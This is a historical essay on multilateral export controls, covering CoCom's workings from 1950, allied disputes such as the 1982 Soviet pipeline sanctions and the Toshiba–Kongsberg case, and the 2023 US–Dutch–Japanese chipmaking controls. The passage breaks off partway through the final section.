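The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) is the longest-running example of American allies limiting their own trade at Washington's request. From 1950 to 1994, its members used common lists of goods to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc and, for most of that time, to China. During the first thirty years, American aid to Western Europe shrank, fear of the Soviet Union rose and fell, and several allies came to doubt US protection. France withdrew its forces from NATO's integrated command but stayed in CoCom.

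### How the committee worked

US officials began asking West European governments for a coordinated embargo in 1948. After talks in Paris in October 1949, six governments formed a Consultative Group to set policy. According to a CIA history, the group agreed in January 1950 to create a permanent committee, which first met in February. The members probably never wrote their agreement down. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes a "gentlemen's agreement" that created no legal obligations. Secrecy helped keep members in, since some European governments might have had to leave if their parliaments had debated the agreement.

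CoCom's founding members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined in early 1950, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Membership stayed at 15 until Spain joined in 1985 and Australia in 1989. The Netherlands and Japan spent four decades in CoCom, while South Korea and Taiwan never belonged. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, Washington made side deals with non-members that could supply controlled technology, first Sweden and Switzerland and later South Korea.

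CoCom had one list for munitions, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Members seldom argued about the first two. They divided the industrial list into goods under embargo, goods they could sell in limited quantities, and goods they could sell if they monitored the buyer's use and reported the sale. They reviewed the lists every few years.

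An embargoed item could still be exported to a communist country if the committee granted an exception, which any member could block by objecting. Suppose a Dutch company wanted to sell a listed computer to a Polish university in 1975. The Dutch government would submit the request in Paris, where delegates met every week, and each delegate would consult his own government. The rules allowed 18 days for an answer, then two more weeks, then further weekly extensions if the Dutch agreed.

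CoCom's unanimity rule let each member veto the others' exceptions, which members of the Wassenaar Arrangement cannot do. The rule also let the United States, in principle, block any cut to the control lists, but this veto was weak in practice because a member that strongly disagreed with a control could stop applying it.

Each government wrote CoCom's lists into its own law and prosecuted its own companies. A member could declare a "national interest exception" and export despite an objection, but a State Department official told the Office of Technology Assessment that this had happened only about 12 times in 30 years. CoCom was less disciplined than that figure suggests, because governments kept many awkward cases away from it. When Britain first proposed selling Harrier jets to China, for example, it approached other governments directly.

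### American aid and the Battle Act

OTA attributes CoCom's creation and early survival to American economic leverage. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, more than three times the value of the region's trade with Eastern Europe. But the embargo list grew as aid fell, which is the opposite of what would be expected if aid bought cooperation. Estimates that OTA cites put the list at 86 items in November 1949 and 270 two years later, by which time annual aid had fallen by more than half.

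Part of that growth came from the committee starting work. But the Korean War also began in June 1950, and West European governments feared that the Soviet Union might attack them next. *Trade as a Strategic Weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988) connects the war with their new willingness to restrict trade. Because the United States was also sending more troops to Europe at the time, it is hard to tell whether the Soviet threat or American protection persuaded the allies.

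Fear of the Soviet Union sometimes made allies less willing to tighten controls. Mastanduno notes that Norway, Denmark and Belgium, which Germany had overrun only a few years earlier, were especially wary of the strategic risks of economic warfare. They feared what Snyder calls entrapment, because an embargo meant to weaken the Soviet Union might provoke it, and they were within its reach.

Members of Congress thought the allies were still selling too much to the Soviet bloc. In August 1951 the House unanimously passed the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act after its sponsor, Laurie Battle. The Senate passed it by 55 votes to 16, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, and President Truman signed it on 26 October. The act required the United States to end aid to any country that knowingly shipped embargoed goods to the bloc. For goods other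 than arms and nuclear materials, the president could continue the aid if stopping it would be "clearly detrimental to the security of the United States". Some senators had wanted a law without this exception.

No president ever cut off aid under the act. When CoCom approved a sale as an exception, the president could cite that approval as grounds for continuing aid. US officials had already argued over threatening the allies in 1950, when the Commerce and Defense departments suggested coercing them if high-level talks failed. The State Department opposed this and, as Mastanduno shows, its view prevailed.

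The threat to cut aid may have influenced allies even though it was never carried out, but OTA could not determine whether it did. The State Department published the details of each sale that the president excused, which may have discouraged some exporters. But carrying out the threat would have weakened the forces that the United States was counting on to help defend the continent, because by 1953 about $2.9 billion of the $4.1 billion in annual aid to Western Europe was military.

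### Shorter lists in 1954, and the quarrel over China

After the Korean armistice in July 1953, Winston Churchill's government pressed for much shorter lists. The United States wanted smaller cuts, but in August 1954 it accepted a revision that removed nearly half the items on the industrial list.

| Part of the industrial list | Before August 1954 | After |
|---|---|---|
| Embargoed | 270 | 167 |
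| Limited quantities | 80 | 23 |
| Monitored | 124 | 62 |
| Total | 474 | 252 |

These figures come from US government records that Mastanduno cites. Before the revision, the United States controlled another 113 items on its own. Afterwards it moved towards its allies by shortening its national list until it was "substantially comparable" to CoCom's. In return, by tacit agreement, the allies improved their enforcement.

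American protection looked conditional at the time. In December 1953 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, had warned that Washington would make an "agonizing reappraisal" of its policy if the Europeans failed to create a joint army. He did not tie the warning to trade, and the allies continued to push for shorter control lists. They apparently did not expect the United States to withdraw troops over a disagreement about machine tools.

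During the Korean War, CoCom's members set up a China Committee and agreed to stricter controls on China and North Korea than on the Soviet Union, a gap officials called the "China differential". The 1954 revision widened this gap. According to a CIA document, the members combined three lists for China: a special list, the new international list and the longer one they had just replaced for the Soviet bloc. A British company could now sell some machines to the Soviet Union but not to China, although nothing prevented the Soviet Union from passing them on.

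On 30 May 1957 Britain announced that it would stop applying stricter export controls to China than to the Soviet Union. Other CoCom members followed, and this "China differential" ended that year. The United States kept its own, much broader embargo on China but did not punish the allies for relaxing their controls.

The Suez crisis had just badly damaged British trust in Washington. In November 1956 the United States had used financial pressure to make Britain halt its invasion of Egypt. The timing fits the idea that an ally matches fewer controls when it trusts its protector less. But relations had begun to recover by March 1957, when President Eisenhower agreed to supply Britain with Thor missiles. Britain also had older reasons to want the change, including Hong Kong's dependence on trade with China, and it had been campaigning for shorter lists since 1953. The dispute therefore began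 before Suez, though the crisis may have made the government more willing to act alone.

The 1958 review sharply cut the embargo list again, to 118 items by July. Before the review, US officials had debated whether an effective control system mattered more than a united allied position. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that in the late 1950s and the 1960s the United States prioritized alliance solidarity and generally accepted its partners' preference for narrow controls.

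### When West Germany complied and Britain did not

The best evidence that dependence on the United States could change an ally's decision comes from an embargo that Washington organised outside CoCom. In November 1962 the United States tried to delay the Friendship pipeline, which would carry Soviet oil to Eastern Europe, by stopping allied exports of large steel pipe. It expected Britain to refuse in CoCom, so it took the proposal to NATO, which adopted it.

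West Germany forced several of its companies to cancel signed contracts. Britain ignored the NATO directive, and Italy and Japan also continued to sell similar pipe. OTA attributes the difference to the greater political leverage the United States had over Bonn. It does not say what that leverage was, but West Germany had more to fear from American displeasure than Britain did, because it bordered the Soviet bloc, had no nuclear weapons and relied on American troops to hold West Berlin, where the wall had gone up only a year earlier.

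West Germany's compliance alone achieved little, because the Soviet Union bought pipe elsewhere and expanded its own production. The pipeline was finished about a year late. West German companies lost orders that competitors in other allied countries could fill. Many Europeans also suspected Washington of protecting American oil companies from cheap Soviet oil. OTA found no proof of this, but the suspicion was still damaging relations in 1979.

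### France after 1966

President Charles de Gaulle doubted that any American president would risk nuclear attack on the United States to defend Europe, especially once Soviet missiles could reach American cities. France tested its own nuclear weapon in 1960. On 21 February 1966 de Gaulle announced that France would leave NATO's integrated military structure, and on 7 March he informed President Lyndon Johnson by letter, according to CVCE's *France and NATO*. He then went to Moscow, where the French and Soviet governments signed the Joint Declaration of 30 June 1966 on cooperation in foreign affairs, science and technology.

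France stayed in the alliance, and Article 5 still applied to it. According to CVCE, France agreed with West Germany in December 1966 to keep 60,000 French troops there, and its chief of staff reached an agreement with NATO's supreme commander in August 1967. De Gaulle had rejected American command of French forces but kept the American promise of help. US troops in West Germany also stood between France and the Soviet army, whatever policy Paris adopted.

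France also stayed in CoCom, and the available figures don't suggest that controls collapsed. The embargo list had 161 items in August 1965 and 156 in September 1969. The committee approved exceptions worth $11 million in 1967 and $8 million in 1968 for all members combined. These figures don't show how strictly France applied the controls, because they exclude any sales that Paris didn't submit to the committee, and CoCom published no record of what each government licensed.

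OTA's interviews with French officials in the late 1970s help explain why France stayed. None of them questioned the need to keep weapons from communist countries, and one called CoCom useful because it "acts as a brake on technology transfer". But the officials disliked CoCom's case-by-case reviews of civilian technology and wanted general guidelines that each government would apply itself. One said France wanted to decide for itself how to guard against the Russians. Another said CoCom did not matter when a country's real interests were at stake.

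France was probably laxer in practice than CoCom's rules required. Other members named France as the most frequent violator, but French officials denied this and pointed to Britain. American businessmen often complained about a sale of French semiconductor technology to Poland that US law would not have allowed. Lind and Mastanduno describe French sales of advanced milling machines to the Soviet Union that broke CoCom's rules and encouraged Japan's Toshiba to make a similar sale. The French government argued that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits.

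CoCom membership constrained France little, since it could press for exceptions or quietly ignore a rule. Leaving would also not have freed French companies from American law. Much French technology came from the United States, and a company that wanted to resell an American item in the Soviet bloc needed a US re-export licence, just as an American exporter needed an export licence. This requirement still applied after de Gaulle withdrew French forces from American command.

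France is therefore good evidence that an ally can lose faith in American protection and still cooperate on export controls, but weaker evidence that the ally will cooperate fully. France had its own reasons to keep arms from the Soviet Union, and its record of cooperation was poor on civilian technology, where its interests differed from Washington's.

### Détente and the American exceptions

Other allies had reasons to doubt US security guarantees during Richard Nixon's presidency. In 1969 Nixon said that Asian allies would have to supply most of the manpower for their own defence, and in 1971 he withdrew one of the two American divisions in South Korea. That summer he announced a visit to China and imposed a surcharge on imports, both without consulting Japan. Senator Mike Mansfield campaigned to halve the number of US troops in Europe.

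These were also the years of détente, the relaxation of tension between the United States and the Soviet Union, and CoCom approved far more exceptions. The value of these exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $124 million in 1972 and $214 million in 1977, more than a tenfold increase even after adjusting for inflation. Lind and Mastanduno write of thousands of exceptions a year, but the counts OTA reproduces are lower.

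| Year | Requests | From the United States | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 |

The remaining requests were withdrawn or still pending. Over the four years, the committee rejected fewer than 2 percent of requests. The United States submitted 42 percent of all requests. In 1976, CoCom approved 95 percent of American requests and 75 percent of those from other members. According to these counts, none of the 101 requests the committee rejected was American. The United States objected to 30 of the 31 requests rejected in 1977.

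This looked like hypocrisy to the Europeans. The United States demanded the strictest embargo but was also the largest source of exceptions, and it vetoed other members' sales while its own went through. It had so many exceptions partly because computers were among the most common items on the list and American companies led the world in making them, so they had more reason to apply. American companies also accounted for only about a quarter of the value of approved exceptions in 1977. But some of the American sales were important. The Nixon administration let the American company Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union precision machines for making ball bearings, which probably helped to improve the guidance of Soviet missiles.

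American delays made the resentment worse. US government auditors examined 76 requests from 1977 and found that the United States held up more cases than other members did, and for longer, and that its delegates often could not explain the delays. French officials suspected that Washington was using the time to help American competitors. In July 1978 President Jimmy Carter refused to let Sperry-Univac sell a computer to the Soviet news agency TASS, and a French company eventually won the contract. Carter reversed his decision in April 1979.

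Lind and Mastanduno report that as Washington asked for more exceptions, other members did too, and some ignored the committee altogether. This fits Lisa Martin's argument that partners cooperate more when the leading country bears real costs itself. It is also harder to blame the looser controls on doubts about US protection, because the United States was loosening them too. A CIA paper lists other causes: the Soviet Union could make more of the controlled goods itself, members wanted the new trade, and countries outside CoCom had begun to supply similar products.

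Japan is a useful test because the Nixon years badly shook its confidence in the United States. It had joined CoCom when it depended on the United States for its recovery and defence. OTA thought that trade with the communist powers and a smaller American presence in Asia might eventually weaken Japan's commitment to CoCom, but in 1979 it found no firm evidence of a conflict with US policy. Japan had a territorial dispute with the Soviet Union and was increasingly worried about Soviet forces nearby. The CoCom list also gave Tokyo an excuse to refuse if China asked for ships or aircraft with military uses. Trade with communist countries remained a small share of Japan's total, and no powerful domestic group was campaigning to leave CoCom.

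### Coercion or bargaining?

Historians disagree about how far the United States imposed these controls. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, whose 1968 book dominated the early literature, argued that Washington controlled CoCom and that West European governments gave in because they depended on the United States militarily. Later scholars, including Alan Dobson, Ian Jackson and Tor Egil Førland, found that American coercion was less successful than he had claimed and that Britain and France in particular softened the embargo. Eloranta and Ojala (2005), in *East-West Trade and the Cold War*, describe these scholars as a revisionist school.

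Mastanduno gives a similar account of coercion. *Trade as a Strategic Weapon* describes winning allied support for economic warfare as by far the hardest task US officials faced, and finds that they chose not to use threats to get it. Allied support grew with fear of the Soviet Union after 1950 and shrank as that fear eased.

*'Economic Warfare' and 'Strategic Goods'* (Førland, 1991) argues that CoCom was meant to weaken the Soviet armed forces, whereas economic sanctions are meant to change a government's conduct. Førland reasons that if Western leaders really believed Moscow was bent on expansion, they should logically have ended trade with it altogether. West European governments shared part of the American aim but did not go that far, probably because they feared the political and economic consequences.

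The disputes of 1954 and 1957 support the bargaining view. The United States wanted longer lists, still gave its allies large amounts of aid and had a law that threatened to end it, yet the allies got shorter lists and kept the aid. A defender of Adler-Karlsson could reply that the most effective coercion leaves no trace, because a dependent government never asks for what it expects to be refused. This cannot explain why Britain repeatedly and publicly asked for shorter lists and got them, but it may be true of the first years, when European governments could hardly ignore the source of their recovery funds.

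West Germany's cancelled pipe contracts are the strongest evidence that American coercion worked, and they suggest that its success depended on the ally. The United States could sway West Germany, which felt most exposed, but not Britain, which had its own nuclear weapons, or even Japan, which did not. Dependence on American protection made pressure more effective on West Germany but did not guarantee that it would work on other allies.

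Members also had a reason to cooperate that had little to do with the United States, since each wanted to be sure that competitors would not take the sales it gave up. Some West German officials told OTA that they valued CoCom partly because it restrained the Japanese, who they thought felt less threatened by Eastern Europe. A common list and a veto over exceptions gave every member some protection against being undercut, regardless of how much it trusted the American guarantee.

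Allies also gave up fairly little trade by cooperating. Trade with the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, was at most 10 percent of CoCom members' total trade, according to Lind and Mastanduno, while China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Habit or mild self-interest could be enough to keep an ally in CoCom, and Washington usually let it bargain over the details. The Reagan administration took a harder line in 1982, when it tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline.

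## The Soviet gas pipeline dispute and the Toshiba–Kongsberg case, 1982 to 1988

In the 1980s the United States twice used its own law against companies in allied countries for selling to the Soviet Union. In 1982 it ordered West European firms to stop supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, and Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed the firms. In 1987 and 1988 it acted against Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway for selling machines that could make submarine propellers. The Japanese and Norwegian governments punished the companies and tightened their export controls. All six countries relied on American protection, which looked firm at the time. President Ronald Reagan was building up the US armed forces, and NATO had agreed in 1979 to host new American missiles in Western Europe.

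### How the pipeline ban reached European companies

The pipeline was to carry gas from Siberia to Western Europe. European companies had already signed contracts to supply equipment for it when Poland's communist government declared martial law on 13 December 1981. Reagan held the Soviet Union partly responsible, and from 30 December he banned US companies from selling it equipment and technical data for refining and transmitting oil and gas. According to the Congressional Research Service (1982), the ban stopped General Electric from exporting patented rotors for the compressors that West European companies were to supply. France and West Germany reaffirmed that they would go on equipping the pipeline, but the question remained more controversial in Italy.

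Officials in Washington disagreed about whether the ban should also cover foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. In February 1982 the State Department opposed this, "at least at this time", because it was still trying to persuade the allies to adopt similar measures, according to a paper in the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982). The allies did not adopt them, and on 18 June Reagan extended the ban to both groups. He said in his *Statement on the Extension of United States Sanctions* (1982) that his aim was "to advance reconciliation in Poland", where he saw little change.

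The regulations that followed on 22 June applied to companies abroad in three ways:

- **American goods.** A company in another country needed US permission to re-export oil and gas machinery or components of American origin.
- **American owners.** Any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was incorporated, needed permission to sell such equipment to the Soviet Union, even if the goods had no American content.
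- **American technology.** A foreign company could not sell the Soviet Union products derived from US technical data if it paid royalties for the data to a firm under US jurisdiction, or if it had promised in a contract to follow US export rules. It did not matter when the data had left the United States.

The technology provision resembles today's Foreign Direct Product Rule. All three provisions applied to contracts that companies were already carrying out.

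The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the European Union, sent a legal protest on 12 August. It argued that a state may regulate conduct on its territory and by its nationals, that a company's nationality depends on where it is incorporated and has its registered office, and that goods and technology have no nationality. The Community also pointed out that Reagan had used the foreign policy section of the US export law, not the national security section, so Washington could hardly claim to be defending itself. Earlier American sanctions on Iran and Cuba had largely exempted companies incorporated abroad.

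The Community also doubted that the ban would work, because the Soviet Union could finish the pipeline by diverting its own production and now had a strong reason to develop better turbines. Siberian gas would supply less than 4 percent of the Community's energy by 1990, which European governments did not consider a dangerous dependence. The ban might also put some subcontractors that used no American technology out of business.

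Europeans also noticed that Reagan had spared American farmers. He had lifted an embargo on grain sales to the Soviet Union in April 1981, and in July 1982 he extended the US–Soviet grain agreement for another year. The Europeans responded poorly to the sanctions, as Lisa Martin's research would predict when sanctions cost the leading country little.

### Defiance, penalties and retreat

Britain used its Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, which lets the government forbid companies to comply with foreign orders. It had passed the act mainly because of American antitrust law, according to *Limits on the Extraterritoriality of United States Export Control and Sanctions Legislation* (Voetelink, 2022). France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, a Texas company, to deliver its compressors. Italy and West Germany issued no comparable orders but urged their companies to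 honour their contracts.

Dresser's subsidiary now faced French penalties if it obeyed Washington and American penalties if it obeyed Paris. It defied the American controls, as the law journal comment *Dresser Industries* recounts. The US Commerce Department responded by denying export privileges to it and to firms in the other three countries, which barred them from receiving American goods or technology. The department soon narrowed the order against Dresser's subsidiary to cover only oil and gas equipment and technology, according to a note in *Dresser Industries, Inc. v. Baldridge* (1983).

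The regulations also led to a court case in the Netherlands. A French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles, had ordered 2,400 strings of geophones from Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent. The geophones, which detect vibrations in the ground, were bound for the Soviet Union, and Sensor refused to deliver them because of the US ban. On 17 September 1982 the district court in The Hague ordered Sensor to deliver them.

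The court first decided that Dutch law governed the contract, because Sensor, the supplier, was based in the Netherlands. A Dutch court could still give effect to another country's rule in some circumstances, but not if that country had exceeded its jurisdiction under international law. The case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1992), lists the possible grounds for US jurisdiction that the court then considered.

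- **Nationality.** A state may regulate its own nationals abroad. But Sensor was incorporated under Dutch law and had its seat in the Netherlands, so it was Dutch whoever owned it.
- **Protection.** A state may act against conduct abroad that threatens its security. The court found that the pipeline ban served American foreign policy instead.
- **Effects.** A state may sometimes regulate conduct abroad that has direct and unlawful effects on its territory. A Dutch company's sale of non-American goods to the Soviet Union had no such effect in the United States.

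The judgment settled what Sensor owed its customer, but no Dutch court could stop the United States from cutting Sensor off from American supplies. The judgment is also a weak precedent against today's chip controls. It concerned goods that were not American in origin and a ban that the United States had not justified by national security, whereas today's controls are justified by national security and often cover American goods. Dutch courts have nevertheless remained willing to enforce contracts despite American sanctions. In 2019 one ordered the software company Exact to keep supplying Cuba after an American investment firm had bought Exact, according to De Brauw's *Terminating contracts due to US sanctions* (2019).

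Reagan lifted the pipeline sanctions on 13 November 1982, less than five months after extending them. He announced that the allies would sign no new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied other sources of energy, would strengthen controls on strategic goods, and would coordinate their export credit policies. France said the same day that it was not a party to the agreement. None of the terms cancelled an existing pipeline contract, and Siberian gas reached Western Europe in 1984, as originally planned. But the United States kept its general claim to control re-exports, which, as Voetelink notes, left some European concerns unresolved.

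### What Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg sold

A propeller's noise depends partly on the shape and finish of its blades. To cut a large blade accurately, a milling machine has to move its tool along several axes at once. In 1982 and 1983, CoCom's rules allowed members to sell controllers, the computers that guide such machines, to the Soviet bloc only if the controllers could direct no more than two axes at once, according to *Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study of the case (Wicken 1988).

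In 1979 or 1980 the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm with an office in Moscow. Wako Koeki found Toshiba Machine, in which the electronics group Toshiba Corporation held just over half the shares. In 1981 Toshiba Machine agreed to supply four MBP-110 milling machines for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high, weighed more than 100 tonnes and could move along nine axes at once. At the Soviet buyers' insistence, the controllers came from Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, Norway's state-owned arms maker, under a contract worth about $2 million.

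Both companies lied to their governments. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry, MITI, that it was exporting a two-axis model to help improve the electricity supply in Leningrad. Kongsberg described its controllers as the permitted two-axis version. The equipment went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad in 1983 and 1984, where engineers from both companies installed it. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Toshiba Machine also sold the Soviet Union four smaller, five-axis machines for $10.7 million without Kongsberg's help, and called them drilling machines.

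These lies were easy to get away with because neither country's customs service could check whether a machine matched its paperwork. Norway had six officials working on export licences, while the US Commerce Department's licensing office had 488, according to *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989). Wrubel also cites a Japanese newspaper report that a MITI memo had described ways for Toshiba Machine to get around CoCom's rules.

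Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, Kazuo Kumagai, Wako Koeki's manager in Moscow, lost his job, demanded money from Toshiba Machine for his silence, and wrote to CoCom in December 1985 when the company refused. Pentagon officials said instead that they had pieced the story together from clues. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) says both accounts may be true.

Japan spent about a year denying the sale. According to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), a CIA officer's account, US officials raised it with the Japanese government in the first half of 1986 and again in December, when the government rejected the charge, relying on information from Toshiba. In January 1987 US officials presented their evidence at a CoCom meeting. Norway began a serious investigation within weeks, but Japan denied the charge again. Japan opened its own inquiry only after American newspapers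 reported the story in April and Congress took an interest, and by July it had admitted the violation.

### Did the machines make Soviet submarines quieter?

Members of Congress had no doubt that the Toshiba–Kongsberg sales had made Soviet submarines harder to detect. Senator Jesse Helms said that NATO could once hear them from 200 miles away and now had to be within 10 miles. One Pentagon official put the cost of regaining the lost advantage at $25 billion to $30 billion. But other estimates ran from $1 billion to $100 billion, according to King's College London, which suggests that nobody had a good way to measure the damage.

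The Soviet Union had other ways of making its submarines quieter. It had learned from John Walker, a spy in the US Navy, how easily the Americans could track its submarines, and it had made its own improvements. Submarine noise also comes from the hull and machinery, not just the propeller. Toshiba claimed that the Soviet Union already had French equipment of this kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*. Wrubel reports that American officials first thought the nine-axis machines had made submarine propellers, then decided that those machines had been used for aircraft carriers and the five-axis machines for submarines.

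The estimates also came from people with an interest in high figures. *The Toshiba Case* reports that many Defense Department officials "used and leaked" the CIA's information to argue for more spending on submarines. The machines were suitable for making better propellers and went to a shipyard that could use them, so they probably helped, but how much is unknown. Japan disputed the American assessment but accepted that its export controls had failed.

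### The punishment, in three countries

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year, which by one estimate cost the company over $100 million. The chairman and the president of Toshiba Corporation resigned, although the parent company denied knowing about the sale. In March 1988 a Japanese court convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The fine was only about $15,000, which revived anger in Congress.

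The changes to Japanese law mattered more in the long run. Japan's 1949 foreign trade act let MITI restrict exports only for economic reasons. In 1969 a Tokyo court ruled that MITI had acted illegally when it used CoCom's rules to keep 19 items out of an exhibition in China, but the ministry went on applying the rules and exporters rarely objected. The 1987 amendments let MITI restrict exports to maintain "international peace and security", according to a paper by the Nomos Corporation of Washington. They also raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three, and made it a crime to attempt an illegal export. MITI increased its export control staff from 40 to 103, and nearly 2,200 companies set up internal compliance programmes. Japan used the amended act to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment in 2023.

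Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, including its Moscow office, and charged the manager with giving false information to licensing officials. It reviewed every export licence Kongsberg had received since 1970. It also proposed a law that would extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten and cover services and technology as well as goods. The government planned to increase its licensing staff by about 50 percent.

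The Senate voted to ban imports from both corporate groups for two to five years, but the administration opposed the ban. State Department papers from September 1987, later released by the CIA, warned that such punishment would reduce foreign support for strengthening export controls. Large American companies also lobbied against the ban because they bought parts from Toshiba. Apple, for example, had no other source for one of its printers.

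The final version, in the Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of August 1988, was much milder. It banned imports for three years from Toshiba Machine and from Kongsberg's trading subsidiary, which Norway had already closed. An order of December 1988, published by the National Archives, barred Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk from US government contracts for the same period, with exceptions, but they could still sell to everyone else. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) explains that Congress held back partly because the US military needed some of the companies' products, including Kongsberg's Penguin missiles.

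The act also let the president punish foreign companies for future serious CoCom violations, and let the US attorney general sue them for the cost of restoring American military readiness. Bown warns that heavier penalties for breaking the rules make allies less willing to add new products to the control list. The Soviet Union collapsed before it became clear how allies would respond.

### Why the responses differed

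| | Pipeline, 1982 | Toshiba–Kongsberg, 1987–88 |
|---|---|---|
| Had the allies agreed to control the goods? | No | Yes, through CoCom |
| Had the companies broken their own countries' laws? | No | Yes, by lying to obtain licences |
| American justification | Foreign policy, over Poland | Military security |
| What the US threatened or imposed | Loss of American goods and technology | Loss of imports and government contracts |
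| What the allies would give up | Contracts in progress and jobs | Little trade, since the machines had already gone |
| Response | Four governments backed their companies | Two governments punished theirs and tightened controls |

Prior agreement on what to control best explains the difference. European governments still supported export controls in general. In January 1982, at CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years, members reaffirmed its aims and began a full review of its industrial list, according to the National Academies' *Assessing Multilateral Export Controls*. Five months later, several of the same governments defied Washington over goods that were not on the list. France did enforce the agreed rules. After the Norwegian investigation exposed illegal sales by Forest-Liné, a French toolmaker, France arrested four of the company's executives.

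The companies' illegal conduct is hard to separate from the CoCom agreement, because CoCom's members wrote its lists into national law. But Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had deceived Japanese and Norwegian officials, which gave Tokyo and Oslo their own reason to act. The two governments could punish the companies without accepting that American law applied in Japan or Norway. In the pipeline dispute, by contrast, a British company that obeyed Washington could break British law.

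Access to the American market clearly mattered to Japan. Toshiba Corporation made about 10 percent of its sales in the United States, and in July 1987 Japan's trade minister made an emergency visit to Washington to try to prevent an import ban, as the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported. Tokyo reversed its position after a year of denials, just as Congress became involved, which suggests that the threat worked. But Kongsberg sold almost nothing in the United States apart from its missiles, and Norway investigated sooner than Japan did. Kongsberg's missile contract with the US Navy may have had a similar effect, since Wrubel notes that losing it could also have cost the company sales to Australia, Canada and Spain.

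Threats of this kind failed in 1982, even though the pipeline companies needed American parts. Complying would have forced the companies to abandon contracts they were carrying out, so lost sales (L in the earlier inequality) were high. In 1987, lost sales were close to zero because Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg had long since delivered the machines. Japan and Norway had to hire inspectors and block future sales they had already promised not to allow.

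Military dependence does not explain the difference. West Germany relied on American troops at least as much as Norway did, yet it defied Washington over the pipeline. It had complied with the 1962 pipe embargo under the same American protection, but that request came through NATO, and West Germany had since developed its own interest in trade with the East. France, which had left NATO's military command, also defied Washington. In both disputes, Washington's penalties concerned trade, and it did not put its military protection at stake.

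Firm security guarantees therefore did not make allies comply with a control they had not accepted. As with the pipeline ban, no multilateral committee agreed to today's chip controls. But the Netherlands and Japan have put much of the equipment on their national lists, so a company that evades those controls breaks its own country's law, as in the Toshiba–Kongsberg case. Bown considers extraterritorial controls unsustainable without that kind of consent, because Dutch and Japanese leaders have to persuade voters that the restrictions serve their own security. Still, blaming Washington may sometimes suit those leaders, when it shields their economies from Chinese retaliation.

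## The 2022 to 2024 understanding with the Netherlands and Japan

In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an understanding with the United States to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. Both governments then presented the controls at home as their own decisions and did not name China in them. US security guarantees looked firmer then than they did from 2025 on. Joe Biden was president, and the war in Ukraine had reminded European governments how much they relied on American military power.

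### The American rules and the gap they left

BIS issued rules on 7 October 2022 to stop Chinese companies from making chips above set levels of performance. The limits were the 16-nanometre generation for processors, 18 nanometres for DRAM and 128 layers for NAND, the memory that stores data long term.

CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* explains that the rules treated equipment in two ways. BIS identified 11 types of machine that are useful only for advanced chips, and would by default refuse to license them for any Chinese-owned factory. For a much longer list of machines that can make both old and advanced chips, whether a sale was allowed depended on the factory. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could still buy these American machines for its 28-nanometre plants but not for its 14-nanometre plants.

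The United States consulted its allies but imposed its controls alone. According to CSIS, it wanted to move fast because Chinese chipmakers were already buying all the equipment they could in expectation of controls. It also wanted to show that it would not ask allies to bear costs it refused to bear itself. Lisa Martin's research on sanctions suggests that accepting those costs first should have helped win their cooperation.

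Acting alone was risky for the United States because Dutch and Japanese companies might take the sales that American companies had to give up. American companies dominated several kinds of chipmaking equipment, and competing with them would have cost billions of dollars in research for little return. But if the Americans were shut out of China, a monopoly there might have justified the expense for a Dutch or Japanese company. CSIS estimated that China would need decades to replace the American machines by itself, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The shorter estimate is hard to reconcile with the cost of developing rival products, but even a slower replacement would have left American companies with new competitors.

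Dutch and Japanese companies together had more than 99 percent of the world market for the main lithography machines in 2019. Washington therefore wanted both governments to stop their companies from selling China substitutes for American equipment or their own advanced lithography machines.

### An understanding without a published text

The Dutch had already stopped licensing EUV machines for China in 2019. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* cites a Reuters report that US officials persuaded them to cancel a licence for a sale to SMIC that July. The open question in 2022 was how far to restrict immersion DUV machines, the generation just below EUV.

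The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, signalled that her country would not simply copy the American rules, according to The Diplomat (2023). In a letter to parliament on 1 December 2022, published in the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2022), she called the American measures "unilateral" and said they affected Dutch companies indirectly, through their American subsidiaries and staff. She said she was talking to Washington about unintended effects on fair competition, but declined to tell parliament other governments' positions in the talks.

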